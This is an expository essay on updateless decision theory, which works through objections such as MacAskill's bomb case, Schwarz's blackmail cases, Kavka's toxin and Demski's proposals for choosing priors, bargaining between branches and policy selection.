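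These last conditions rule out reputation, punishment and future predictors. To compare policies, suppose taking Left is free if it is empty, and let D be the loss in dollars that would be as bad for the agent as burning to death.

| Response to seeing the bomb | If the forecast is right | If the forecast is wrong | Expected loss by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take Left | Left is empty, no loss | Bomb in Left, death | D × 10⁻²⁴ |
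| Take Right | Bomb in Left, $100 lost | Left is empty, no loss | Just under $100 |

Taking Left is the better policy unless D is more than about 10²⁶, which is roughly a trillion times what the world economy produces in a year. People who drive across town to save $100 accept a far greater risk of death than one in a trillion trillion. Left can also be the better policy with a much less accurate predictor. If the agent regards burning to death as equivalent to losing a billion dollars, Left is better as long as the predictor errs less than once in ten million predictions.

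An updateless agent with ordinary values therefore takes Left, even though it can see the bomb. Causal and evidential decision theorists pay the $100 and live. MacAskill finds functional decision theory's advice here much less plausible than even the worst recommendations of the other two theories.

Some of the horror comes from the size of the numbers. A commenter on MacAskill's post points out that most people wouldn't press a button that pays $100 and has a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death, even though no predictor is involved. The commenter suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making errors more common. Left is then the better policy if the predictor is wrong less than one time in eleven. An updateless agent that sees the fine in Left will still choose Left, losing $1,000 when it could have lost $100, so the objection still applies, though less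 vividly.

The case also depends on what the predictor showed the simulated agent. If the simulated agent saw an empty Left box, the best policy is to take Left when it is empty and Right when it holds a bomb. That policy has an expected loss of 10⁻²² dollars, and an updateless agent that sees the bomb will pay the $100 like anyone else. MacAskill's objection therefore works only if the simulated agent saw the bomb and the note.

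How the predictor makes her forecast also matters. MacAskill observes that she might know only that Scots tend to choose one way and the English another. If she forecast Right only because the agent was Scottish, the agent's policy did not affect the forecast, and an updateless agent would have no reason to choose the bomb.

### Guaranteed payoffs

MacAskill objects that taking Left violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent with no uncertainty about the state of the world or what each act would bring should choose the act with the highest utility. MacAskill says a similar principle for near-certainty would work just as well, in reply to the possible objection that a careful reasoner is never completely certain of such things.

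The principle is attractive, but it isn't neutral. Another commenter notes that someone who pays Parfit's driver after reaching town also violates it. People who would pay the driver already reject the principle, so it is a clear statement of the updateful view but gives them no new reason to accept that view.

MacAskill also explains why taking Left might seem right to some people. Philosophers can evaluate characters, rules and dispositions as well as acts, and the best disposition may produce acts that are not the best. He suggests using causal decision theory to assess each of these separately. An agent could then have good reason to become someone who cooperates in prisoner's dilemmas, even though defecting would be the right act in each. He declines to call such cooperation "rational irrationality", because the disposition is rational and the act, which is evaluated separately, is not.

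Demski, replying under the post, defends taking Left as a policy. He argues that it is optimal under the probabilities that define the problem, and that the odds are a trillion trillion to one that agents who take Left do better than agents who don't. He compares someone who complains about seeing the bomb to a gambler who loses a bet with those odds in his favor and then calls the bet irrational. Another commenter compares MacAskill's argument to mocking plane crash victims for having boarded.

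These comparisons show that the policy was a good one to have, but they leave out what makes the bomb case hard. The gambler has already lost the stake and the passengers can't get off the plane, whereas the agent can still avoid the loss by taking Right, which the policy rules out. A passenger who sees before boarding that a wing is on fire should stay on the ground, and an updateless passenger would, because nobody's forecast depends on what the passenger does.

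Demski has a better argument. He thinks a decision problem should specify how agents come to be in it, and that a theory should be judged by how its followers fare over that whole process. MacAskill's description includes the predictor's error rate, so it already refers to outcomes other than the one the agent sees. Demski's argument therefore answers the objection without altering the case. He accepts that the agent will burn, but offers a standard by which it still chose well. MacAskill can reply that an agent looking at a bomb has no reason to care how well its policy does elsewhere. Neither has an argument that the other must accept.

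MacAskill doubts that the prior is a sensible standard even in ordinary life. Someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has tried both and prefers hummus, should obviously choose hummus. Demski answers that the prior also supports choosing hummus, because "choose whichever I turn out to like" is a better policy than "choose avocado". Demski is right, so the example doesn't count against using the prior as a standard.

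Other defenders deny that taking Left gives up a guaranteed payoff. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* emphasises that the agent and the predictor both depend on the agent's decision procedure, just as a calculator's answer and a correct forecast of it both depend on addition. If the predictor were perfect, an agent that would take Left could never see the bomb, so only agents that take Right would face MacAskill's problem, and none of them would burn. This reply assumes that the predictor makes no errors, so it doesn't help the rare agent whose choice was predicted wrongly.

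### Schwarz on options that have gone

Wolfgang Schwarz presents his objections to functional decision theory in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In one of his cases, a blackmailer knows a secret that would ruin you and asks for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely reliable at predicting who will pay, but can make mistakes. You are certain you will never face such a situation again, so refusing can't deter anyone.

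Functional decision theory recommends refusing to give in to blackmail, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane because "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table" once you are already facing the blackmailer.

A commenter objected that the theory would recommend paying if the demand were small enough and the blackmailer careless enough. Suppose the demand is $1 and exposure would cost $100,000. If the blackmailer threatens payers with probability a and refusers with probability b, paying costs a × $1 on average and refusing costs b × $100,000. Refusing is the better policy only if refusers are threatened less than one hundred-thousandth as often as payers. Schwarz agreed that the details matter, but a blackmailer could be reliable enough to meet that condition, and his objection applies in that case.

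Supporters of functional decision theory often argue that its followers end up richer. Schwarz replies that this depends on which agents are compared. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, anyone who takes both boxes gets $1,000 more than they would have got by taking only the large one, whether it is full or empty. Causal decision theory therefore does better when the agents compared face the same choice, but functional decision theory can do better across whole populations, because its followers usually see a full box. Schwarz accepts that selfish agents often do better on average under functional decision theory, but he would rather test a theory across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. He admits he can't prove that his test is better.

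An agent making its last choice can no longer change which problems it faces, so Schwarz's test compares the only outcomes the agent can still affect. The population test shows why it might have been good to be a different agent. Anyone who treats that as a reason for acting now must already think that acts should be judged by the policies they belong to.

Much of the intuitive support for paying Parfit's driver may come from gratitude or respect for promises. A case that a commenter proposed and Schwarz restated makes it easier to judge the policy argument apart from these motives. Alice pays Fred $20 on Monday for walking her dog, and on Friday she asks for $9 back. She convinces him that on Monday she worked out that functional decision theory would tell him to return it, that this amused her, and that she would otherwise have paid him only $10. A policy of returning the money leaves Fred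 with $11 and a policy of keeping it leaves him with $10, so judged by the prior, he should return it. But he has already earned the $20 and has it in his wallet, and he made no promise. Many people who would pay the driver will probably hesitate here, although the two cases have the same structure.

In one of Schwarz's cases, someone is deciding whether to have a child. Having one would make them miserable, but they have reason to believe that their father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory had recommended against having children, they might well not exist. They value existing, even miserably, so the theory recommends having the child. Unlike the harm in the bomb case, this misery doesn't depend on a rare error. One commenter called the comparison unfair, because followers of the theory are choosing between a miserable life and no life, while causal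 decision theorists are choosing between a miserable life and a good one. Schwarz's point still applies to the person making the decision, because they already exist.

He also suggests making agents resist blackmail by changing what they care about. Someone with enough pride would rather be ruined than pay, so under causal decision theory they should refuse. Similarly, a farmer that valued keeping its word at more than 10 units of grain would ship. But that farmer still gains something by keeping the pact, so its choice doesn't test whether an agent should keep a commitment when it has nothing to gain.

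### Whether the chooser is real

In the bomb case, if the simulation saw a bomb and a note, an agent that sees them might be the simulation. A commenter on MacAskill's post argues that the agent should take Left because it is almost certainly a simulation. That is correct for some agents, but the probability of being a simulation depends on what the agent expects to do.

Suppose the agent expects to take Left. The simulation always sees the bomb, while the real agent sees one only if the predictor made an error. If the agent gives equal weight to each position it could be in, its chance of being real is about one in a trillion trillion. Taking Left saves the real agent $100 if the chooser is simulated, but kills the chooser if it is real. An agent that cares about the real agent's money will therefore take Left unless D is more than about 10²⁶, the same threshold as before.

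Now suppose the agent expects to take Right. The simulation and the real agent will then both see the bomb, so the chance of being real is about one half. Taking Left would mean an even chance of burning to death to save $100, so the agent takes Right. An updateful agent can use this argument to justify taking Left if it already plans to, but the argument gives it no reason to switch if it plans to take Right, even though taking Right is the worse policy judged by the prior.

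The simulation reply changes the case because an agent that may be simulated doesn't know what its act will bring about, so Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't apply to it. If the predictor used some other method, the doubt disappears, and the commenter who proposed the argument agrees that the agent should then take Right. Someone else suggests that any model accurate enough to predict a conscious agent might itself be conscious. That would bring the doubt back, but it is a claim about minds that decision theory can't settle.

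The reply is also weaker if the agent is selfish. One commenter explained that a simulation that cares only about itself gains nothing from either choice, because it will end as soon as it chooses. Only the real agent has anything at stake, so a selfish agent that is unsure which it is should take Right. Somebody answered that, before it looked, such an agent would have wanted to bind itself to take Left. The commenter agreed but pointed out that the agent hadn't done so, and admitted to having no reply to an agent that makes this point.

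According to a related argument made in response to Schwarz, the person facing the blackmailer could be a merely hypothetical version of you, whose refusal is why the real you receives no threat. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he could do would make him hypothetical. An agent can reasonably wonder whether it is a simulation, because simulations actually run. It is much harder to see how an agent could wonder whether it is a possibility that never happened.

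### Branches that did not occur

An agent could be certain that it is real and still care about what would have happened otherwise. One of MacAskill's commenters, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagines a version of counterfactual mugging in which the agent wins $2 or loses $1. An agent that has lost can see paying the $1 as what lets it win $2 in the other half of the possible worlds. The commenter complains that Guaranteed Payoffs stops agents from cooperating with themselves across those worlds.

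This argument is strong if the other worlds exist. On some interpretations of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a quantum coin toss occurs somewhere. If the predictor's rare error were a quantum event of this kind, then for every agent that burned, about a trillion trillion others would save $100 each, or 10²⁶ dollars in total. An evidential decision theorist who cared equally about all of them could take Left using its present probabilities, because its choice would be evidence about what the predictor forecast in the other branches.

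But adding people who benefit greatly also changes MacAskill's case, in which the agent was supposed to gain nothing for anyone. The argument is much weaker when a digit of pi replaces the coin, because then the alternative could never have happened.

Someone might still care about outcomes that they believe exist nowhere. Expected utility theory allows this, and an agent with such values can pay the mugger without treating the payment as a loss. Those values answer the objection for agents that have them. But they don't give a farmer that cares only about its actual stores a reason to keep its commitment, and neither does telling the farmer that its policy was a good one.

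### Kavka's toxin

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a case in which neither simulations nor other branches can help. A billionaire offers you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If at midnight you sincerely intend to drink it the following afternoon, you will receive a million dollars in the morning. You don't have to drink it, and if you form the intention, the money will be in your account hours before the time comes to drink it.

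Most people would accept a day's illness for a million dollars. But by the afternoon, you will already have the money or not, and drinking the toxin will only make you ill. If you know this at midnight, it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to drink. *On the Rationalist* (2009) reports Kavka's conclusion that you can't form the intention and so can't win the money. In *Examining boxing and toxin*, Goldstein (2003) compares you to a player of Newcomb's game who wants to be a one-boxer by temperament until the moment of choice, and then to have an unplanned change of temperament and take both boxes.

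The billionaire pays for an intention, not for an accurate forecast of what you will do. You can't plan to intend sincerely, collect the money and then change your mind, though that would be most profitable, because someone who plans to change their mind doesn't intend to drink. An agent that knows its own plans can therefore either drink and be paid, or not drink and get nothing. Drinking is the better policy according to the agent's prior, so an updateless agent can form the intention and will then drink.

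An agent with the money in the bank and the vial in front of it knows it isn't in a simulation, because nobody needed to simulate the afternoon. No coin was tossed, so there is no other branch in which it might have lost. Its only updateless reason to drink is that drinking is part of the best available policy. An updateful agent can't get the million dollars without some way to bind itself, because it can foresee that the next day it will have good reason not to drink.

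This gives the agent a strong reason at midnight to be someone who will drink the toxin. It doesn't show that pouring the toxin away would be a mistake once the intention has earned the money. An agent that intended to drink and then unexpectedly reconsidered would have the million dollars and avoid the illness. Defenders of updateless choice can reply that an agent open to such reconsideration would seldom have formed the intention. That is true, but it only concerns which disposition is best to have at midnight, when the intention is rewarded.

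### Whether a past self has any authority

On Brian Hedden's view in *Time-Slice Rationality*, the agent with the vial is not bound by what it intended the night before, even if it feels bound. He argues that when we evaluate rationality, the relation between a person at one time and the same person at another is not importantly different from the relation between two people. He applies the terms "rational" and "irrational" to the person at a moment, which he calls a time-slice.

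In *Reasons without Humans*, Lenman divides Hedden's view into two claims. Synchronicity is the claim that each requirement of rationality concerns a single time. Impartiality is roughly the claim that your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times should count in the same way as your beliefs about other people's attitudes.

On this view, last night's intention binds the agent no more than a stranger's intention would. An old plan can still be useful evidence. If an agent has lost its records over a very long life, its old plan may reflect something it knew and has since forgotten, and it should then take the plan as seriously as advice from a well-informed stranger. But the farmer hasn't forgotten anything relevant. It knows why it made the pact, as well as things its earlier self did not.

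However, Hedden acknowledges that time-slice rationality also conflicts with conditionalization, the rule that requires agents to update their old probabilities on new evidence. If earlier plans have no authority, neither do earlier probabilities, so an agent must form its beliefs from the evidence it has now.

Defenders of updateless choice can reply that an agent can judge policies without obeying a past self. It could decide now to evaluate policies by some fixed set of probabilities, whether or not it ever held them, and Synchronicity would permit this. Hedden's view is therefore a bigger problem for resolute choice, which relies on a plan the agent actually made, than for updateless choice. But it also means that an updateless agent can't justify using probabilities it doesn't now hold by saying that it once held them.

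Critics have asked whether rational requirements can apply only to single moments, since reasoning takes time. Podgorski argued in 2016 that extended mental processes have rational requirements of their own. Responding in *Mental Processes and Synchronicity*, Hedden finds Podgorski's cases unconvincing but allows that processes such as reasoning might have requirements, provided these derive from more basic requirements on single times. Carrying out a plan is also a process. If a requirement to finish it had to derive from what is rational at each moment, it would give the agent no extra reason to take the last step, where finishing brings only illness.

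### A divided view

Someone can reject causal decision theory and still be torn about the bomb. They may be sure that they should cooperate with an exact copy of themselves, and fairly sure that they should take only one box when its contents are hidden, but unwilling to burn to death for a policy. This position has some logic, because when they cooperate or take one box, they don't yet know what they will get and can expect to do better by choosing that way.

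It is hard to justify one-boxing only when the contents are hidden, though. A friend who could see into the opaque box would advise taking both boxes whatever was in it, so the one-boxer is already refusing an act that they know a better-informed friend would recommend. Evidential decision theory can make the choice depend on what the agent itself has seen, but its followers must then avoid looking into the box, and some would pay not to look. Somebody who finds that absurd has a reason to keep one-boxing even after seeing the contents.

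Part of the disagreement is about what "rational" means, as on the commitment reading of updateless choice, but an agent that agreed with its critics about the word would still have to decide what to do. Suppose a government has promised to answer a nuclear attack with one of its own, and its enemy's predictions that it would do so have so far prevented war. The enemy attacks anyway. The government must now decide whether to launch, even though retaliation would kill millions of people and save nobody, and there will be no later enemies to learn from it.

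Someone who would hold fire here but would pay Parfit's driver may be responding to the size of the loss. The size of the loss can't settle the matter in principle, because however terrible the unlucky case is, the bomb policy can still be better by the prior if that case is rare enough. Responding to it may still be a sensible precaution. Guaranteed Payoffs stops an agent from doing obvious harm because of a calculation that might be wrong, and an agent that gives it up has to rely entirely on the probabilities it uses to judge its policies.

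## Which earlier beliefs should govern

In the bomb case, the agent knows exactly how often the predictor errs. Outside thought experiments, agents have to form their own probabilities, and they start out knowing very little. Over a long life an agent will hold many different sets of beliefs, so if it judges policies from an earlier standpoint, it has to decide which one.

### The same coin every week

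*A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (Demski, 2024) describes a predictor that uses a single coin toss to play counterfactual mugging forever. The coin lands heads, and the agent pays $100. A week later the predictor asks for another $100 based on the same toss, and explains that it will keep returning every week. If the coin had landed tails, the predictor would also have come every week, and would have paid the agent $10,000 each week that it predicted the agent would have paid on heads. The $1,000 prize in the earlier example would work the same way.

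| Weekly payments | Expected gain by an even prior | Result if heads | Result if tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $450 | −$100 | $1,000 |
| 100 | $45,000 | −$10,000 | $100,000 |
| 10,000 | $4.5 million | −$1 million | $10 million |

After ten thousand weeks, or about 192 years, an agent that has always paid is $1 million poorer, and it has known since the first week that it would never receive the prizes. Yet under an even prior, the last payment is worth $450, the same as the first. An updateless agent with that prior pays every time if it can afford the payments and values every dollar equally.

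If the coin were tossed afresh each week, an agent that pays would lose $100 in about half the weeks and win $1,000 in the rest. After 10,000 weeks, its net gain would almost certainly be within a few per cent of $4.5 million. The expected value is the same with a single toss, but then the agent that pays never receives the gains, however many times the game is repeated.

Whether this counts against paying is debatable. Wei Dai, replying to Demski, saw nothing wrong with paying every week. Another reader noted that the predictor could have come once and asked for a recurring payment. Demski accepted that his opening example would mostly persuade people who already half agreed with him, and came to prefer a different argument.

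### Learning from a broad prior

That argument is about how an agent learns which problem it faces. In thought experiments, the agent starts with a prior that fits its situation, so nobody has to explain how it learned that the predictor is honest or the coin is fair. A real agent must learn such things, and it can only do so if it starts with a broad prior that gives some weight to a great many possible worlds, including strange ones.

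Those strange worlds can then determine what an updateless agent does. Demski imagines Lizard World, whose inhabitants richly reward any agent that has an updateful policy. Suppose an agent starts with a 1 in 1,000 probability of being there instead of on Earth. A policy of paying the mugger on Earth adds 0.999 × $450, or $449.55, to its expected value. If the lizards' reward is worth more than $449,550, refusing to pay, as an updateful agent would, adds more. The agent therefore refuses, even though it can see that it is on Earth, where it will never receive the reward.

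Dai objected that any theory that uses probabilities has this problem. An ordinary Bayesian might never eat apples because it suspects that a god who otherwise never intervenes will reward it for this after death. Demski replied that an updateful agent has more ways to avoid the problem, since evidence can lower the probability of such a god and a teacher can correct the agent's estimates. Neither helps an updateless agent with the lizards, because only their prior probability counts. Both kinds of agent would struggle to rule out a god who leaves no trace. But many strange hypotheses conflict with something the agent will observe, and those can keep influencing an updateless agent long after it has stopped believing them.

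### A standpoint that moves forward

Demski instead proposes letting the governing beliefs catch up with the evidence after a delay. Pₙ denotes the beliefs the agent would have after updating on everything it observed up to time n. At time t, the agent follows the policy that is best according to P_f(t), where f(t) may lag far behind t but eventually passes any given time. He calls this condition Eventual Learning.

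For example, an agent might judge its policies by the beliefs it held at half its present age. If it first meets the weekly predictor when it is 1,000 weeks old, it will pay until it is about 2,000 weeks old, losing $100,000 in total. It then stops because its governing beliefs include the result of the toss.

The governing beliefs can also change gradually. Let p be their weight on heads. Paying is worth $1,000 × (1 − p) − $100 × p, which is positive when p is below the usual threshold of 10/11, or odds of 10 to 1. Suppose the agent starts at even odds and treats each visit as evidence that doubles the odds on heads. Although the agent has seen the coin and is certain how it landed, the weight it uses to score policies changes only gradually.

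| Pieces of evidence counted | Odds on heads | Weight on heads | Expected value of paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | $450 |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% | $267 |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 80% | $120 |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 89% | $22 |
| 4 | 16 to 1 | 94% | −$35 |

The agent pays on the first four visits and stops after the fourth piece of evidence. It loses $400 on heads and would have won $4,000 on tails. With Demski's $10,000 prize, the threshold would be 100 to 1, so the agent would pay seven times.

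However, stopping is a mistake according to the original prior. Over 10,000 visits, an agent that stops gives up 9,996 payments worth $450 each, or almost $4.5 million. An agent that foresaw this before the toss would pay a great deal to keep its governing beliefs from changing. Demski raises this objection to his own view through an imaginary critic, who says that any agent that updates has a reason to turn itself into one that does not.

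### Which prior is the right one

Demski replied in 2024 that he knew of no proof that an updateless agent would leave itself unmodified. He and his colleagues have since sketched such proofs, but his main complaint is that the agent's prior may be bad. The critic says that an updateless agent departs from the best act in its present situation only when it has a good reason. Demski answers that a reason can come from the prior without being a good one, as with a reason based on Lizard World.

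The critic then argues that an agent has to trust its prior, because the prior is the best description of the world it can give. Demski points out that people often trust beliefs they cannot write down. Alice may think Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers because he has seen more, and she may think the same about her own beliefs next year. The critic replies that she needs no new prior for this, because her policy can already include relying on those beliefs once she learns them. This works only if her present mind can represent everything she might later believe, which it may not be able to do, since her later mind may be at least as large.

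Demski also asks the critic to choose a prior for a machine that will follow updateless decision theory and already has the correct human values. The critic would give it the human prior, but nobody can state that prior exactly. Suppose people had narrowed it down to two candidates, and a machine that split its weight evenly between them would cause a catastrophe by the standards of the correct one. People would want the machine to find out which candidate was correct and then use it. He thinks people are in the same position themselves, because they are still working out which prior they ought to have.

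This is a good defence of revising a prior that one never fully endorsed. It is a weaker defence in the weekly mugging, where even odds were right before the toss and seeing heads doesn't reveal any error in them. Martín Soto made a similar point in his reply, arguing that an agent that changes its prior because it notices it is in the losing world is simply updating, and loses the benefits of not updating. Demski answered that the agent could pay some of the time and so get part of each benefit. Soto agreed that this is possible across several decisions, but the agent must still either pay or refuse in each one.

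### Bargaining between branches

An agent might justify paying only sometimes by treating its possible worlds as parties to a negotiation. Scott Garrabrant and a researcher who writes as Diffractor both suggested this to Demski. The agent looks for a policy that all the parties could have agreed on, instead of averaging over hypotheses with fixed weights. One standard method, Nash bargaining, picks the option that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over what each would get without an agreement.

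Demski works through a case in which the agent has $500 and the predictor will come five times. He assumes both branches would have nothing if they failed to agree. With a prize of $1,000, the figures are as follows.

| Payments | Wealth if tails | Wealth if heads | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $1,500 | $400 | $950 | 600,000 |
| 2 | $2,500 | $300 | $1,400 | 750,000 |
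| 3 | $3,500 | $200 | $1,850 | 700,000 |
| 4 | $4,500 | $100 | $2,300 | 450,000 |
| 5 | $5,500 | $0 | $2,750 | 0 |

The average is highest if the agent pays every time, but the product is highest if it pays twice. The product is also highest at two payments with Demski's larger prize. If the agent could pay for part of a visit, the best number of payments would be 2.25. At that point, bargaining has in effect raised the weight on heads from one half to 10/11, where a further payment neither gains nor loses anything.

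The result depends heavily on what each branch would have without an agreement. An agent that refuses on heads keeps its $500. Compared with that, any payment leaves the heads branch worse off, and as Demski acknowledges, the tails branch has nothing to offer it in return. A bargain has to benefit both branches, so the heads branch has no reason to agree. But suppose a second predictor makes the opposite offer on the same coin, asking for $100 on tails and paying $1,000 on heads. An agent that would pay both predictors ends up $900 ahead however the coin lands, so both branches have reason to agree.

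*Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) turns the idea into a definite rule. The fallback π₀ is the policy that an updateful agent would follow. For hypotheses H₁, H₂ and so on, the agent chooses the policy π that maximises

Πᵢ (E[u | Hᵢ, π] − E[u | Hᵢ, π₀])

where Πᵢ multiplies the gains of all the hypotheses together. Demski's example is a machine built by people who value either puppies or rainbows but don't know which. The two are equally likely, and the machine will find out within seconds. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. If each hypothesis cares only about the world in which it is true, the best policy by the prior is to find out what people value and make that. It has an expected value of 95, against 50 for always making rainbows.

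But suppose that, under each hypothesis, what the machine would have made in the other world matters just as much. Always making rainbows is then worth 0.5 × 200 = 100, while making what people value is still worth 95. An updateless machine would therefore make rainbows even after learning that people value puppies. Demski's rule prevents this, because the puppy hypothesis scores 90 under the fallback and 0 under an all-rainbow policy. No policy improves on the fallback for both hypotheses, so the machine makes what people value.

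One reader asked what is wrong with making only rainbows if neither hypothesis's values depend on which world is real. Demski replied that this is fine if the even split describes what people want, but wrong if people have one true set of values and don't know which. He admits that his rule also fails when two hypotheses have exactly opposite values. No change can benefit both, so even a change that benefits every other hypothesis doesn't count as an improvement. A broad enough prior will contain many such pairs. He suggests that a policy might need to benefit only a large coalition of hypotheses.

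In counterfactual mugging, the rule's answer depends on how one divides the prior into parties. If heads and tails are separate parties, paying leaves heads worse off than the fallback, so the agent refuses. If both results belong to a single hypothesis, such as "the coin is fair and the predictor honest", the agent averages within that hypothesis and pays, even if it is asked every week. *Geometric UDT* also considers weighting the parties by their probabilities, which generally makes the division matter less. But no weighting can help a party that only loses, so an agent using this rule still needs a reason to choose one division over another.

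### Choosing what to learn from

How a predictor makes its prediction sometimes determines what an agent should update on. *Doubts about Updatelessness* considers a predictor that pays $2 if a hidden bit is 1, provided that the agent would pay $1 if it were 0. The agent can first look at a second, visible bit, which matches the hidden one 75 per cent of the time. Paying regardless of the visible bit is worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50 on average. Paying only if the visible bit is 1 is worth 0.5 × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1) = $0.625, so the agent should look at the visible bit and act on it.

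As with the practice tosses for a coin of unknown bias, this works only if the predictor holds the visible bit fixed when it works out what the agent would have done. The proof is Good's, with policies in place of acts. An agent should therefore update on everything the predictor holds fixed, and be updateless only about what the predictor varies. This rule doesn't excuse the weekly payer from paying, because that agent's predictor varies the coin every time. The rule is useful to an agent that knows its predictor, but it doesn't help an agent work out what sorts of predictors to expect.

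Soto doubts that any rule can settle the matter in general, because the benefits of learning conflict with those of coordination. An agent that lets its actions depend on a fact can no longer coordinate with the selves it would have been if the fact had been different. An agent that knew exactly where each benefit would arise could have both. For example, if it expected to need the trillionth digit of pi only for a television quiz, it could resolve to compute the digit for that question and then forget it. But agents rarely know this much about their own futures.

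An agent also can't learn everything first and decide afterward what to use. If that decision depends on what it has learned, the information has already affected its choices. Otherwise, the agent has decided without using the information, which is what it means to be updateless. Soto therefore regards what to update on as a free parameter that each agent has to set using its beliefs at the time.

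He has also given a formal account of the options, in which an agent updates on a fact if any of its decisions would have been different had the fact been different. This is broader than replacing a prior, since an agent that follows a signpost counts as updating on it. An updateless commitment is then a set of facts that the agent will not let its decisions depend on.

Suppose the farmer could learn whether its land will fail, whether the road to its neighbour is open, and whether the neighbour is still alive. It could commit to ignoring any combination of these facts, from none to all three, which gives eight possible commitments. Ignoring only the news about its land seems sensible if the farmer wants to keep the pact but not send grain down a flooded road or to a dead neighbour. Ignoring news about both the land and the road is more updateless than ignoring news about the land alone.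 But ignoring only the land news is neither more nor less updateless than ignoring only the road news, so an agent cannot choose how updateless to be on a single scale.

If there are infinitely many possible facts, there are uncountably many sets of facts that an agent could choose to ignore, and no finite rule describes most of these sets. An agent also hasn't thought of most of the facts it might learn, so it has to adopt a general filter without knowing everything the filter will let through. A crude filter, such as ignoring any message that contains a certain word, is easy to predict but will often be wrong. A more intelligent filter requires understanding each message before rejecting it, and by then part of the agent has learned what it was supposed to ignore.

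### Facts of mathematics

Choosing a standpoint is harder for the agent when the coin is a distant binary digit of pi, because a result it once gave a 50% chance was never possible. Demski asks readers who would happily pay on the same coin every week whether they would also pay every week on the same digit.

To keep paying, an agent must judge the offer by the beliefs it held before it learned the digit. Those beliefs must still include an understanding of arithmetic, or the agent couldn't make sense of the offer. *Two Types of Updatelessness* finds no natural line between the knowledge the agent should keep and the knowledge it should ignore. If the bet is on whether some enormous number is prime, the agent needs to know what a prime is, but it is much less clear how many quick tests for primes it should ignore.

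An agent that has to learn how to reason doesn't start with coherent probabilities, as an ideal reasoner learning only about the world could. Garrabrant and others model such an agent using logical induction, in which simulated traders bet on mathematical statements and the market prices serve as the agent's probabilities. In the long run, no trader with limited computing power can keep making money from the market, so the prices become sensible. But the early prices can be almost anything, and Demski and colleagues call the resulting prior "terrible". Early on, the agent might assign a probability of 60 per cent to a conjecture and 60 per cent to its negation. There is little reason to follow a policy because it looks best according to such beliefs.

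Such an agent also cannot plan for every later state of belief. Its beliefs change as it thinks, even if it observes nothing, so Demski and colleagues treat its whole state of belief as its observation. A policy then assigns an act to every such state. To score policies, the agent needs probabilities for statements that list all its beliefs at a given time, but those statements are far longer than any it has beliefs about at that time. Sam Eisenstat has proposed extra constraints that would supply the missing probabilities, but the agent would still need sensible beliefs about each policy's consequences.

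An agent could avoid searching for a starting point by using the beliefs it has when it decides to become updateless. *Disentangling Four Motivations for Acting in Accordance with UDT* notes that the commitments it acquires will then depend on what it would have endorsed at that moment. This gives a definite answer, but a rather accidental one. In the coin case, the agent's commitments depend on whether it rewrites itself before or after it learns the result.

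Predictors have trouble with mathematics too. A predictor has to work out what the agent would have done if the digit had been different, but a false digit conflicts with every correct way of calculating it. *Doubts about Updatelessness* describes a hypothetical predictor that alters only the calculations it recognises. In its simulation, an agent that uses a familiar method will get the false digit, while one that uses an obscure method will still get the true one. The two agents may therefore get different rewards even if they behave identically in the real world.

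A very capable agent that knows the real digit could even exploit such a predictor. It could agree to pay when the real digit is the winning one, since the payment is then only imagined and costs it nothing, and refuse otherwise. *Doubts about Updatelessness* concludes that these problems have more to do with controlling what a predictor computes than with caring about impossible worlds. On that reading, an agent has no reason to pay over a digit of pi unless some predictor's calculation depends on how the agent would respond.

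### A small reasoner that directs a larger one

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) offers a practical compromise. The agent reasons for a short time and uses the beliefs it has reached to choose a policy. It then reasons for much longer, and the policy determines how it acts on the results. With Pₙ for the agent's beliefs after n steps of reasoning, and f(n) much smaller than n, it chooses

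π* = argmax_π E_f(n)[u | the agent does π(Pₙ)]

and then does π*(Pₙ). The expectation uses the beliefs of the small reasoner, and the act depends on those of the large one.

Suppose the small reasoner thinks for an hour and the large one for a year. If finding the digit of pi takes a month, the small reasoner still gives even odds and chooses to pay. If it takes ten minutes, the small reasoner already knows the digit and refuses to pay when that digit loses. The method also solves the version of Newcomb's problem in which UDT 1.1 loses a million dollars by thinking too long. The small reasoner chooses to take one box, and even a fairly weak predictor can foresee this.

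The outcome then depends on how long the small reasoner runs. With less time, it knows fewer digits and so can coordinate in more cases, but its judgement is worse. Demski has no principle for balancing the two and calls the method a dirty trick. One commenter proposed having a still smaller reasoner choose how the small one directs the large one. Soto answered that each extra layer protects the agent from more unwelcome information but leaves the first decision to a reasoner with worse judgement.

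An agent can learn some facts too early for delaying its updates to help. Suppose a creator runs an agent only if it foresees that the agent will plant flowers, which the agent finds unpleasant but better than never existing. A small reasoner that doesn't yet know whether it exists will choose to plant them. If it starts out with sensory data or facts about itself, it knows that it exists and has no reason to plant them.

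The method also seems to fail in a puzzle called Troll Bridge. The agent occasionally tries out a policy as an experiment to keep its beliefs accurate. A troll blows up a bridge whenever the agent crosses it as an experiment, but never when the agent crosses because it thinks crossing is best. Suppose the agent could prove that crossing leads to an explosion. It would then cross only as an experiment, and the bridge would explode. So if the claim were provable, it would be true. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that an agent that can prove this conditional can also prove the claim itself. The agent therefore stays away from a bridge it could have crossed safely. Making the small reasoner slower only delays the discovery. Demski had not checked the proof in detail, and a commenter doubted that it works.

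For a long-lived agent, the most important defect may be that the policy is fixed once the small reasoner has chosen it. The policy can include instructions for improving itself, but only if the reasoner saw the need for them in its hour of thought.

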